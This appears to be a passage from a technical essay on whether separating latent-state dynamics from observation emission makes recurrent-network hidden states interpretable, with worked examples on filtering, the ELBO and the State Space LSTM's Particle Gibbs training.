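# Whether separating latent state dynamics from observation emission makes recurrent neural network hidden states interpretable

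## Recurrent networks, latent states and emission models

A sequence model assigns probabilities to data that arrive in order, such as the words of a text, the pages a person visits on the web or the readings of a sensor. Most sequence models carry a summary of the past, usually called the hidden state, from one step to the next. In a recurrent neural network, the hidden state is a vector of numbers that the network computes from earlier data. In state space models, an older family from control engineering and statistics, it is an unobserved quantity that the data depend on, such as the true position of an aircraft tracked by radar.

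Some models use a neural network to update an unobserved state over time (the transition) and a separate probabilistic component, the emission model, to give the distribution of the data for each value of that state. Designers of such models often cite interpretability as a reason for the separation. Zheng, Zaheer and colleagues wrote in *State Space LSTM Models with Particle MCMC Inference* (2017) that the hidden states of recurrent networks are "often hard to interpret", and they separated transition from emission partly for that reason.

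### Recurrent networks

Write x_t for the observation at step t. A recurrent network keeps a vector s_t, the recurrent state, and updates it with the same learned function at every step:

s_t = RNN(s_{t-1}, x_{t-1}),  x_t ~ p(x; g(s_t))

The function g turns the state into the parameters of a probability distribution. For text, these are the probabilities of each word in the vocabulary, and for a real-valued signal they might be a mean and a variance. The simplest version of the update multiplies the old state and the latest observation by weight matrices, adds the results and applies a squashing function such as tanh to each coordinate. The weights and the data up to step t-1 determine s_t exactly, so only the draw of x_t is random. Training adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of each observation given the ones before it.

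This simple network has trouble learning across long gaps because the training signal tends to shrink towards zero as it passes back through many squashing steps. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a memory cell with additive updates and learned gates that set how much old content stays, how much new content enters and how much of the cell passes to the rest of the network. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell, and each coordinate of its state is a weighted average of the old value and a proposed new one. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) compared the three at roughly equal numbers of parameters in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*. On one set of speech recordings, the average negative log-probability of the test data (lower is better) was 7.62 for the tanh network, 1.26 for the LSTM and 0.88 for the GRU. The three performed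 similarly on four collections of polyphonic music.

Gates affect how long information lasts in s_t but don't determine what that information is. Training scores only the predicted distribution of x_t, so no term in the objective ties a coordinate of s_t to a named quantity. Reordering the coordinates, and the weights to match, gives a network with exactly the same predictions. The state can also have many coordinates. The translation network in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) had 1,000 units in its encoder state.

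A few units have an interpretable role. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs on text one character at a time and found cells that tracked line length, quotation marks and brackets. Such cells seem to be the exception. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) describes most units as having no clear interpretation, and cites work in which the interpretable units were no more important to performance than the others. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reports that in text models, a single unit responds to many words and a single word affects many units.

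### Latent states, transitions and emissions

A state space model describes observations in terms of a latent state z_t, which is not itself observed. The transition model specifies how z_t changes over time, and the emission model specifies how z_t produces the observations.

In a hidden Markov model the latent state takes one of K values. A table of K × K probabilities gives the chance of moving from each value to each other value, and every value has its own distribution over observations. Speech recognition and the analysis of biological sequences were among its classic uses. A linear dynamical system has a vector of real numbers in place of the K values:

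z_t = A z_{t-1} + noise,  x_t = C z_t + noise

Both noise terms are Gaussian. The matrix A carries the state forward and the matrix C maps it to what the instruments record.

A tracked vehicle is the standard example. Let z_t hold its position and velocity, and let one step last one second. Then A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which add the velocity to the position and leave the velocity unchanged, and C is the single row (1, 0), which selects the position. A vehicle at 10 metres moving at 2 metres per second will be at about 12 metres one second later, though wind may shift it slightly. The sensor might read 13 because of measurement error. No sensor measures the velocity, but z_t includes it, and a series of position readings is enough to estimate it.

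The vehicle's two coordinates have names and units because an engineer derived A and C from physics. Lin and Michailidis (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Approaches for State Space Models*, note that subject-matter theory often dictates the state transition and observation functions in engineering and the natural sciences. The neural versions they review replace these with learned functions, which helps when nobody knows the true mechanism, but the state coordinates then no longer get names and units from theory.

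For all these models the joint probability of states and observations splits into the same kinds of factor:

p(x_{1:T}, z_{1:T}) = p(z_1) × ∏_{t=2}^{T} p(z_t | z_{t-1}) × ∏_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t | z_t)

Here x_{1:T} means the whole sequence from step 1 to step T. The first product contains only transition terms and the second only emission terms. Ghojogh, Sepanj and Ghojogh (2026) point out in *On the Relation of State Space Models and Hidden Markov Models* that hidden Markov models and linear Gaussian models share this structure and differ in whether z_t is a category or a continuous vector.

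The split assumes more than the chain rule of probability, which allows z_t to depend on every earlier state and observation, and x_t to depend on all of those and on z_t. The factorisation above removes most of these dependencies. Given z_t, earlier observations do not help predict x_t, so observations can depend on one another only through the latent states. A model can relax part of this assumption and still keep the two components separate. For example, the State Space LSTM of Zheng and colleagues lets z_t depend on all earlier latent states through an LSTM but keeps the emission term p(x_t | z_t) unchanged.

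A recurrent network also has an output function, g, which resembles an emission model. *Dynamical Variational Autoencoders* (2020), a review of neural latent-variable models for sequences, notes that a recurrent network with a probabilistic output has the same diagram as a state space model, except that its internal state is deterministic rather than random. The two also differ when the recurrent network predicts its own data, because each observation then goes back in as an input and affects the next s_t. In the tracking model, the state affects the observations, but the observations do not affect the state. A bad radar reading may well change an estimate of the vehicle's position, but it does not change the position itself.

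### Filtering and smoothing

These estimates of the latent state z_t are probability distributions, called posteriors or beliefs. Filtering computes p(z_t | x_{1:t}), which uses only the data up to time t, while smoothing computes p(z_t | x_{1:T}), which also uses later data.

Filtering alternates between two operations. The prediction step pushes the last belief through the transition model:

p(z_t | x_{1:t-1}) = Σ_{z_{t-1}} p(z_t | z_{t-1}) p(z_{t-1} | x_{1:t-1})

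The update step multiplies the result by the emission probability of the new observation and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

p(z_t | x_{1:t}) ∝ p(x_t | z_t) p(z_t | x_{1:t-1})

With continuous states an integral replaces the sum.

A simple example is a machine with two states that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits the symbol a with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2, and otherwise emits b. The initial belief assigns probability 0.5 to each state.

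The first symbol is a, so the weights are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for state 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for state 2, and the belief in state 1 becomes 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. The machine may switch states before the next symbol, which lowers the belief to 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second a gives weights of 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.592 and 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052, which raises the belief to 0.592 / 0.644, or about 0.92. If a b follows, the same calculation lowers the belief to 0.56.

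| Step | Symbol | Belief in state 1 before the symbol | Belief in state 1 after it | Probability of the symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | a | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 3 | b | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

The last column requires no computation beyond the filter, because it holds the totals that the update step uses for rescaling. The product of its entries, about 0.096, is the probability of the whole sequence under the model. Maximum-likelihood training raises the logarithm of this probability.

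Smoothing revises earlier beliefs using later observations. The b at step 3 has probability 0.26 if the machine was in state 1 at step 2, and 0.74 if it was in state 2. Weighting the step 2 beliefs by these probabilities and normalizing lowers the belief in state 1 from 0.92 to 0.80, so it is a little more likely that the machine had already switched. The general algorithm first filters forward through the whole sequence, then smooths in a backward pass from the end.

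For the linear dynamical system with Gaussian noise, the belief is always Gaussian, and the Kalman filter computes its mean and variance exactly. In the vehicle example, suppose the predicted position is 12 metres with a variance of 4, and the sensor reads 13 metres with an error variance of 1. The filter moves the estimate by 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 of the discrepancy, to 12.8 metres, and the variance falls to 0.8. The estimate would move less if the sensor were noisier.

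### Three things that "hidden state" can mean

The phrase "hidden state" can refer to the recurrent state s_t, the latent state z_t or the posterior over z_t, and confusing them leads to errors in arguments about interpretability. In the two-state machine, z_2 is either state 1 or state 2. The posterior after two symbols is the pair (0.92, 0.08), which gives the probability of each state based on those symbols and would be different for an observer who had seen different ones. A recurrent network trained on the machine's output would have a vector s_2, computed deterministically from the data, whose coordinates need not resemble either z_2 or the posterior.

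Of the two probabilistic objects, s_t has more in common with the posterior. Both are deterministic functions of past observations, and both serve to predict the next one. Choe, Shin and Spencer (2017), in *Probabilistic Interpretations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give conditions under which the match is exact. Suppose some function φ maps the filter's belief vector to the recurrent state, in such a way that updating the belief and then applying φ gives the same result as applying φ and then running the network's own update. If the starting points agree and the network's output function gives the filter's prediction, then network and filter assign the same probabilities to every next symbol. The network may use far fewer dimensions than the hidden Markov model has states, which is why Choe and colleagues treat recurrent networks as compressed, nonlinear approximations to filtering. (With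 the indexing used here, s_t contains data only up to step t-1. Its counterpart at step 2 is therefore the predicted belief of 0.74 and not the 0.92 that follows the second symbol.)

Choe and colleagues credit Jacob Andreas with the observation that a recurrent unit encodes something like "the whole table of probabilities" from the filter rather than one hidden state. To reproduce Andreas's experiment, they built a hidden Markov model with two states and three symbols, trained recurrent networks to infer the current state over eight steps, and compared the results with exact filtering. Networks can learn to approximate the filter in this setting, although some of the larger ones fell short, which they attribute to a training set of only 20,000 examples. The task was easier than learning from text or sensor data alone because the true states were available as training targets.

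The distinction also matters for separated models, because researchers cannot observe z_t in real data. When they plot the "latent state" of a trained model, they are plotting a posterior over z_t, usually its mean or a sample from it, and that posterior is often approximate.

### The evidence lower bound

The approximation is needed because exact filtering is possible only for hidden Markov models, linear Gaussian models and a few related models. With a neural network in the transition or emission model, the integrals in the prediction and update steps generally have no closed form, so the probability of the data can't be computed exactly either. Engineers have long used workarounds, such as replacing a nonlinear function with a linear one near the current estimate, or tracking many weighted guesses of the state. Lin and Michailidis describe a different approach as the de facto standard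 for complex neural state space models.

It uses an inference network, a neural network with the observations as its input and an approximate posterior q(z | x) as its output, typically in the form of Gaussian means and variances. Training adjusts this network together with the transition and emission models so as to maximise the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) ≤ log p(x)

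The expectation E_q averages over latent states drawn from q. Its negative is the reconstruction loss, which is low when those latent states make the observed data probable. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are identical. Here it penalizes the approximate posterior for differing from the prior p(z), the distribution over latent states before any data are observed. The ELBO is lower than log p(x) by exactly the divergence between q(z | x) and the true posterior, so it equals log p(x) when the inference network reproduces the true posterior perfectly.

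The first step of the two-state machine can be used to check the bound. The symbol a had probability 0.5, whose natural logarithm is −0.693. With the exact posterior (0.8, 0.2) as q, the reconstruction loss is 0.500 and the divergence from the even prior is 0.193, so the bound is −0.693, equal to the log probability. With the prior as q, the divergence falls to zero but the reconstruction loss rises to 0.916, which makes the bound worse by 0.223. An inference network that returns the prior regardless of the data has undergone posterior collapse, and its latent state carries no information about the data.

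For sequences, the bound is a sum over time steps. Each step after the first has a reconstruction term containing log p(x_t | z_t) and a divergence between q(z_t | z_{t-1}, x_{1:T}) and the transition model's prediction p(z_t | z_{t-1}). The emission model appears only in the reconstruction terms and the transition model only in the divergence terms, so the separation in the factorisation carries over to the training objective, but both kinds of term are averaged over latent states drawn from q. The same inference network is also used for every sequence in the data set, and *Dynamical Variational Autoencoders* warns that this is likely to leave a larger gap to the true posterior than fitting q separately to each sequence.

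### State space layers such as Mamba

The term "state space model" now also refers to a family of neural network layers without latent random variables. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, acknowledge that the term has "a very broad meaning", which includes hidden Markov models and Kalman filters, but reserve it for their own family. A Mamba layer computes s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t and outputs C_t s_t, with coefficients that depend on the current input. This resembles the linear dynamical system without the noise, but the output is a signal for the next layer, not a distribution over observations. Lin and Michailidis therefore class such layers as input-output modules, which assume no latent process that generated the data. Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Linear Attention*, explain that the input drives the state forward in a Mamba layer, whereas a Kalman filter treats it as noisy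 evidence about the state. The recurrence in *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) is richer but still deterministic, and large language models already combine Mamba-2 layers with attention. *KalMamba* (2024) uses a Mamba network inside a probabilistic state space model and infers beliefs by Kalman filtering, while Shaj and colleagues build the filter into the layer itself. In both cases, the added probabilistic model separates state dynamics from observation emission, which a plain Mamba layer does not do.

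## What "interpretable" means for a hidden state, and the argument for separation

Papers that call a hidden state interpretable rarely define the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) divides its meanings into two broad groups. Transparency concerns how a model works: whether a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, whether each part has an intuitive explanation, and whether the training algorithm has known properties, such as reaching a unique solution. Post-hoc explanation draws useful information from a trained model, for example by finding similar cases, and need not show how the model works. A model can be interpretable in one sense but not in another. For example, the training of linear models is well understood, but nobody can follow the calculations of one with enough inputs, and a compact neural network might be easier to follow.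 Lipton concludes that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability should specify which definition they mean.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, object that much of the field relies on "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers often declare a class of models, such as sparse linear models, interpretable and then look for the best predictor within it. Claims about separated models can take the same form, since state space models have a reputation for interpretability that designers of neural versions hope to keep. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three ways to check such claims: experts can use the model in their work, lay people can do simplified tasks with it, or researchers can compute a proxy such as sparsity without involving anyone else. The check should match the claim, so a proxy does not establish that a model helps doctors.

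Interpretability still has no agreed definition. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model is interpretable to a user if translating the model's result into familiar terms gives the same answer as translating the input first and reasoning from it unaided. Interpretability then depends on the user and comes in degrees. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) has three premises: the model and user agree on what each concept means, the concepts fix the output, and the rules combining them are simple enough for the user to follow. All three premises concern the model and its user. But a hidden state may also represent something in the world, such as whether a boiler is on, and it can represent this incorrectly even when the user understands the model perfectly.

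### Four standards for a hidden state

For a hidden state, these ideas give four separate standards:

1. Naming: a person can say what the state's values stand for.
2. Recovery: the state matches the process that generated the data, up to a stated transformation.
3. Readability: a person can read the rule by which the state changes.
4. Intervention: the model's output depends on the state as the reading says, so changing the state changes the output as predicted.

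An invented example shows how they differ. A thermostat log records the change in a room's temperature each minute, and a hidden Markov model with two states models these changes. The temperature rises by an average of 0.10 °C a minute in state 1 and falls by an average of 0.05 °C a minute in state 2. State 1 continues into the next minute with probability 0.9 and state 2 with probability 0.95. An engineer names the states "heating" and "idle".

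To test whether people can name a state, researchers can show them what it emits. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues did this in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) for topic models, whose latent topics are distributions over words. They took a topic's five most probable words, added an intruder that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and asked people to find it. Most people can pick out "apple" from a list of animals, but if the words have no common theme, they have to guess and will be right about one time in six. The researchers compared three topic models on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The model that generally predicted unseen text best had the topics that people found hardest to recognise, so a model that fits the data better can have states that are harder to name.

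A name for a hidden state can be wrong even if people agree on it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn against projecting human concepts onto a model's internal structure. They also note that automatically written descriptions of network features can score well even on random structure.

Recovery requires a comparison with something outside the model. In a simulation the experimenter knows the true states, and with real data an independent record may serve, such as the boiler's own switching times. The transformation needs stating because some differences are harmless, as when a model calls heating "state 2" and idle "state 1". For continuous states, Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, give the common criterion that each learned coordinate must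 be an invertible function of one true factor, in any order. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports that a widely used correlation score for this match can give false positives as high as 0.97 out of 1 when the true factors are correlated with one another. Moran and Aragam add that a well-determined factor may still have no clear meaning, as in principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which they vary most.

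Readability can be tested by forward simulation, Doshi-Velez and Kim's term for giving a person an explanation and an input and asking them to predict the model's output. For a transition rule, the input is the current state and the output is the next one. A person can work out from the four probabilities in the thermostat's table that heating lasts ten minutes on average and idling twenty. A table for 500 states would have 250,000 entries. Readability doesn't depend on whether the rule is true. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats interpretability as mainly a matter of a model's form, separate from its scientific content, and by that measure the thermostat's table would be just as readable if its probabilities were wrong.

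The test for intervention is to change the state by hand and observe the output. Switching the thermostat model from idle to heating should raise the predicted temperature change from −0.05 to +0.10 °C. It is not enough that a classifier can work out the boiler's status from the state. Joshi and colleagues point to language models in which a classifier reads a concept accurately from the internal activations, but pushing the activations in the direction the classifier uses does not reliably change behaviour. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formalises the standard by calling an explanation faithful if it predicts the observed effects of a specified set of interventions within a stated tolerance. The model's training must also have covered the altered states. If a continuous state represented the boiler's water temperature, setting it to 300 °C would reveal little,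 because no such value would have occurred in training.

Small changes to the thermostat model make it fail any one of the standards while it meets the other three:

| Change to the model | Naming | Recovery | Readability | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log contains unlabelled controller codes in place of temperature changes | Fails | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Afternoon sun warms the room as fast as the boiler does, and sunny minutes also fall in state 1 | Meets | Fails | Meets | Meets |
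| A large LSTM sets the probabilities of the next state | Meets | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| The forecast comes from a network that uses recent temperatures and ignores the state | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails |

With unlabelled codes, the two states could match the boiler's on and off periods exactly, but nobody without the controller's manual could tell which was which. In the sunny room, people would agree on the name "heating" even though the boiler was off for much of the time in that state. The last case could arise if an engineer trained the state on the boiler's switching record and built the forecast separately. The state would then label the boiler accurately, but changing the state from idle to heating would not change the forecast.

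### What proponents claim

Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty of interpreting recurrent networks' hidden states to the networks' complex transition function. They propose to "separate the state space from the sample space" (the set of possible observations). They write that the probabilistic link between the two in their State Space LSTM "brings additional interpretability".

They give two reasons. The first is that the latent states may represent the real dynamics behind noisy observations, which is a claim about recovery. The second is that when the latent states are topics, the emission model also learns to group similar observations, which helps in naming the states. Neither reason addresses whether the LSTM's own update rule is readable, although they had complained about that kind of rule.

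Some of the same researchers had made a stronger claim for an earlier model. In *Latent LSTM Allocation*, Zaheer, Ahmed and Smola (2017) argued that an ordinary LSTM needs so many parameters to model records of online activity that it becomes "uninterpretable", whereas a model that groups actions into topics and learns the dynamics of the topics is "highly interpretable". In a follow-up, *Uncovering Hidden Structure in Sequence Data via Threading Recurrent Models*, Zaheer, Silva and colleagues (2019) reported that the earlier model had shortcomings on data with abrupt changes in behaviour, but still called it interpretable.

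Recent work still makes this claim. *Interpretable time series analysis with Gumbel dynamics* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which each latent state selects or blends a few linear rules for predicting the next observation from the last. In one version, a recurrent network determines how the states change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the state dynamics nonlinear, but maintain that the model stays interpretable because the states still correspond to recognisable patterns of movement. They consider several standards of interpretability separately. The linear rules can be analysed mathematically, and a score measures how well a simple classifier predicts experts' labels from the inferred states. They call this score only a proxy for interpretability, and treat whether the data determine the states as a further question.

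### The argument in six premises

None of these papers sets out its reasoning as a formal argument. Six premises are needed to reach the full conclusion that separating transition from emission makes the hidden state interpretable in a way that an ordinary recurrent state is not. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation is worthless unless it could refute the explanation. Each of the six premises can be checked in this way, since some finding would show it to be false.

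1. The variable that the emission model describes is the one that carries the dynamics. Suppose a boiler always shuts off after 15 minutes, and a recurrent vector separate from z_t counts the minutes. The model could then label two moments "heating" while expecting ten more minutes of heat after one and none after the other. The emission model would explain the label but not the counter. The premise is false of any model in which another vector improves the prediction of the next latent state once z_t is known.

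2. The emission model lets a person say what the latent state's values mean. Chang and colleagues' intruder test could refute this, if people did no better than chance. So could a study in which people gave the same state incompatible names.

3. The data fix the latent state up to harmless relabelling. Moran and Aragam explain why this is not automatic. If some invertible function transforms the latent state and the emission model undoes the transformation, the observations stay the same. Changing the units of a coordinate in this way does no harm. But if the true coordinates are the temperatures of the boiler and the walls, a model could instead learn their sum and difference, and neither coordinate would keep its original meaning. Two parameter settings that differ in this way but give the same distribution of observations would be a counterexample. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*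 (2025) recommends making the whole set of equally good explanations visible, since reporting a single one of them is arbitrary.

4. Training finds that variable. Even if the data single out one answer, the optimiser may stop somewhere else. Posterior collapse would refute the premise. Repeated training runs that fit equally well but disagree about the states would also count against it. Wang and colleagues warn of a less obvious failure, in which a very flexible inference network makes up for the limitations of the transition model. The fit is then good but the dynamics are less interpretable, so they give the two networks a similar structure.

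5. A person can read the transitions. This would be false if people who had the latent history and a description of the rule still couldn't predict what the model would do next. The description also has to be true of the model. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes explanations that reproduce a model's outputs from explanations whose steps match the model's internal steps. A small table fitted to an LSTM's predictions might do the former without the latter.

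6. An ordinary recurrent network offers none of this. If researchers could name the contents of s_t, obtain the same ones from each training run, read the update rule and predict the effect of changing the state, then separation would not be what makes a state interpretable. Partial success would also weaken the premise. The cells that track quotation marks and brackets in Karpathy and colleagues' text models are evidence of this kind.

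If one premise fails, some of the standards may still be met. Naming depends mainly on premise 2, recovery on premises 3 and 4, and readability on premise 5. Intervention has no premise of its own, because in a strictly separated model z_t is the only direct influence on x_t. Resetting z_t therefore changes the distribution of x_t exactly as the emission model specifies, although the change may be negligible after posterior collapse. Later observations may not change as expected if premise 1 fails, because another vector may hold part of the memory.

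## The State Space LSTM: an LSTM over latent states

The State Space LSTM grew out of models of online behaviour. A web service might want to predict a user's next page visit or search query, but there can be hundreds of thousands of possible items, many of which serve the same purpose. Someone who searches for tents and then sleeping bags is probably planning a single trip. In 2017, Zaheer and colleagues proposed Latent LSTM Allocation, which groups the items into topics and uses an LSTM to learn how topics follow one another. Later that year, Zheng and colleagues extended the idea to other kinds of latent state and replaced the training algorithm. They presented the result, the State Space LSTM, at a workshop on Bayesian deep learning.

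The topics come from Latent Dirichlet Allocation, an older model in which every document has its own mixture of topics and every topic is a distribution over words. The model generates each word by drawing a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic, so word order makes no difference. An LSTM does use word order, but it predicts words directly, without topics. The probabilities that the three models assign to a sequence show how Latent LSTM Allocation combines the other two:

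- Latent Dirichlet Allocation: ∏_t Σ_{z_t} p(z_t | document) p(x_t | z_t)
- LSTM: ∏_t p(x_t | x_{1:t-1})
- Latent LSTM Allocation: Σ_{z_{1:T}} ∏_t p(z_t | z_{1:t-1}) p(x_t | z_t)

In Latent Dirichlet Allocation, the sum over topics is inside the product, so each word can be handled separately once the document's mixture is known. Latent LSTM Allocation is much harder to train because each topic affects all the later ones, so the sum is outside the product and covers every possible sequence of topics.

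The advantage is a smaller network. In Zaheer and colleagues' model, the LSTM's output layer has one row of weights per topic, whereas a plain LSTM's has one per word. With 200,000 words, 1,000 topics and an LSTM state of 500 numbers, the output layer has 500,000 weights instead of 100 million. The topic model also stores a count of each word in each topic, but most of these counts are zero.

### How the model generates a sequence

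At each step, the State Space LSTM of Zheng and colleagues does three things:

1. The LSTM updates its state from the previous latent state: s_t = LSTM(s_{t-1}, z_{t-1}).
2. The model draws a new latent state: z_t ~ p(z; g(s_t)).
3. The model draws an observation: x_t ~ p(x; h(z_t)).

The function g turns the LSTM's state into the parameters of a distribution over latent states, and h turns the latent state into the parameters of a distribution over observations. The LSTM takes the previous latent state, z_{t-1}, as input rather than the previous observation, x_{t-1}. Zheng and colleagues consider this an advantage because the observations are noisy.

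The state s_t involves no randomness of its own, so substituting it away leaves a joint probability with only latent states and observations:

p(x_{1:T}, z_{1:T}) = ∏_{t=1}^{T} p(z_t | z_{1:t-1}) p(x_t | z_t)

Only the transition term differs from that of a hidden Markov model, because it depends on all the earlier latent states.

Zheng and colleagues describe two versions. In the Gaussian version, z_t and x_t are real-valued vectors. The LSTM supplies the mean g_μ(s_t) and covariance g_σ(s_t) of the next latent state. The emission model can be the linear one from the vehicle example, with mean C z_t + b and covariance R, in which case least squares gives the emission parameters directly.

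In the topic version, which is the same as Latent LSTM Allocation, z_t is one of K topics. The LSTM supplies a probability for each topic through a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The emission model is a table φ of word probabilities, which training estimates by counting:

φ_{w,k} = (n_{w,k} + β) / (n_k + Vβ)

Here n_{w,k} is the number of times the training algorithm has assigned word w to topic k, n_k is the total number of words assigned to topic k, and V is the vocabulary size. The small constant β keeps words that have not yet occurred in a topic from having zero probability. For example, suppose a topic has 10,000 assigned words, of which 240 are "album", with V = 200,000 and β = 0.01. The probability of "album" in that topic is 240.01 / 12,000, or about 0.02.

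### A readable topic and an unreadable memory

Two quantities in the model could be called its hidden state, and the topic z_t is easier to interpret than the recurrent state s_t. The topic comes with a list of probable words, so a person can often name it, while s_t is a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers with no such list.

Suppose the current topic is "camping gear" for two users of a search engine, but one was reading about national parks beforehand and the other about baking. The emission model gives both users the same distribution over the current query, but the LSTM might give "hiking trails" a probability of 0.5 as the next topic for the first user and 0.1 for the second. The name of the current topic doesn't explain this difference, which comes from the information about earlier topics in s_t.

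Premise 1 of the six-premise argument fails whenever the LSTM uses anything beyond the latest topic. Premise 5 is also doubtful, because the transition rule is an ordinary LSTM applied to topics instead of words.

The list of earlier topics determines s_t exactly, but being able to read that list is not enough to make s_t interpretable. An ordinary LSTM's state is also an exact function of readable inputs, the earlier words, and knowing them has not made its states interpretable. The State Space LSTM does reduce the number of different inputs, from perhaps 200,000 words to 500 topics, which makes the network easier to experiment with, although there are still 125 million possible sequences of three topics.

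Interventions give a similarly mixed result. Switching z_t from camping to baking has a predictable effect on the current query, but the new topic also enters the LSTM at the next step, and its effect on later topics cannot be predicted without running the network.

In 2018, a NeurIPS reviewer raised much the same doubt about a related model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a linear state space model. The designers said the linear structure made the model more interpretable, but the reviewer asked whether the network would learn a mapping so complex that it would be hard to understand how the inputs affected the prediction.

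### Why the usual backward pass fails

Training the model requires inferring which latent states probably produced the observations. In a hidden Markov model, the backward pass of smoothing stores the probability of all later observations given each of the K possible values of z_t. These K numbers per step are enough because the future depends on the past only through z_t.

In the State Space LSTM, the future depends on the whole sequence of latent states so far, so a backward pass would need a value for every possible sequence. With 500 topics, there are about 10^27 sequences of ten steps. Treating z_t and s_t together as a single state makes the model Markov but doesn't reduce the number of values needed, because s_t generally differs for each sequence of topics.

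Two quantities remain easy to compute if the earlier latent states are held fixed:

α_t = p(x_t | z_{1:t-1}) = Σ_{z_t} p(z_t | z_{1:t-1}) p(x_t | z_t)

γ_t = p(z_t | z_{1:t-1}, x_t) ∝ p(z_t | z_{1:t-1}) p(x_t | z_t)

α_t is the probability of the new observation, and γ_t is the distribution of the new latent state given that observation. They resemble the two steps of a filter, except that a filter averages over all possible earlier states, while α_t and γ_t are conditioned on one particular history.

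In a model with three topics, the LSTM might predict the next topic from some history with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The next word is "album", which has probability 0.001 in topic 1, 0.02 in topic 2 and 0.0005 in topic 3.

| Topic | LSTM's prediction | Probability of the word | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

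The products sum to 0.00665, which is α_t, and dividing each product by this total gives γ_t. The LSTM gave topic 1 the highest probability, but "album" is twenty times as probable in topic 2 as in topic 1, so γ_t gives topic 2 a probability of about 90%.

For the Gaussian version, the sum over z_t becomes an integral, and α_t is a Gaussian density with mean C g_μ(s_t) + b. The formula in the paper has a slip in the covariance. It uses the inverse of g_σ(s_t), but the correct covariance is

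R + C g_σ(s_t) Cᵀ

In the earlier vehicle example, the predicted position had a variance of 4 and the sensor an error variance of 1, so readings should scatter around the prediction with a variance of 5. The printed formula would give 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, which would mean that greater uncertainty about the position makes the readings easier to predict. This is probably a misprint, since the accompanying formula for γ_t uses the inverse correctly.

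### The factored shortcut

Latent LSTM Allocation dealt with the missing backward pass by sampling each topic separately. Zheng and colleagues write the assumption behind this as

p(z_{1:T} | x_{1:T}) ∝ ∏_t p(z_t | z^old_{1:t-1}) p(x_t | z_t)

where z^old is the sequence of topics from the previous round of sampling. Each new topic takes account of the old topics before it and of its own word, but not of the other new topics.

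For example, suppose a text contains the words "bank" and "deposit", and the model has one topic for rivers and one for money. Each word is equally probable under either topic (rivers deposit sediment). The first word's topic is equally likely to be rivers or money, and the LSTM has learned that the second word has the same topic as the first with probability 0.95. In the previous round, the first word had the river topic.

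| Topics of "bank" and "deposit" | Exact posterior | Factored sampling |
|---|---|---|
| River, river | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Money, money | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| River, money | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Money, river | 0.025 | 0.475 |

In the exact posterior, the two topics differ only 5% of the time. With factored sampling, they differ half the time, because the second topic follows the old first topic rather than the new one. An LSTM trained on these samples would learn that topics hardly persist, even though it started out predicting that they do. Zheng and colleagues warn more generally that treating each time step independently offsets the flexibility the LSTM was supposed to add.

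Later words also have no influence on earlier topics in this scheme. If the next word is "loan", both "bank" and "deposit" probably belong to the money topic. Exact smoothing would revise their topics accordingly, but the factored version leaves them unchanged.

### Sampling whole paths with Particle Gibbs

Zheng and colleagues replaced the factored shortcut with Particle Gibbs, an existing method that samples complete sequences of latent states. It keeps a set of candidate sequences, called particles, and extends them all one step at a time. For each training sequence, one round goes as follows:

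1. Keep the path from the previous round as one of the particles, known as the reference path.
2. At each step, let every other particle choose an existing path to continue, with better-weighted paths more likely to be chosen.
3. Extend each of those paths by drawing a latent state from its γ_t.
4. Weight every particle by its α_t, which is the probability that its history gave to the observation that actually occurred.
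5. After the last step, draw one particle according to the final weights and trace its path back to the beginning.

The weights let later words affect earlier topics. In the "album" example, the particle's history gave the word a probability of 0.00665. A second particle with a different history, from which the LSTM predicts the three topics with probabilities (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), would give "album" a probability of 0.01615. After normalization, the weights are 0.29 and 0.71, so at the next step a new particle would continue the second path 71% of the time. Histories that predict the later words badly tend to be dropped, along with their early topics.

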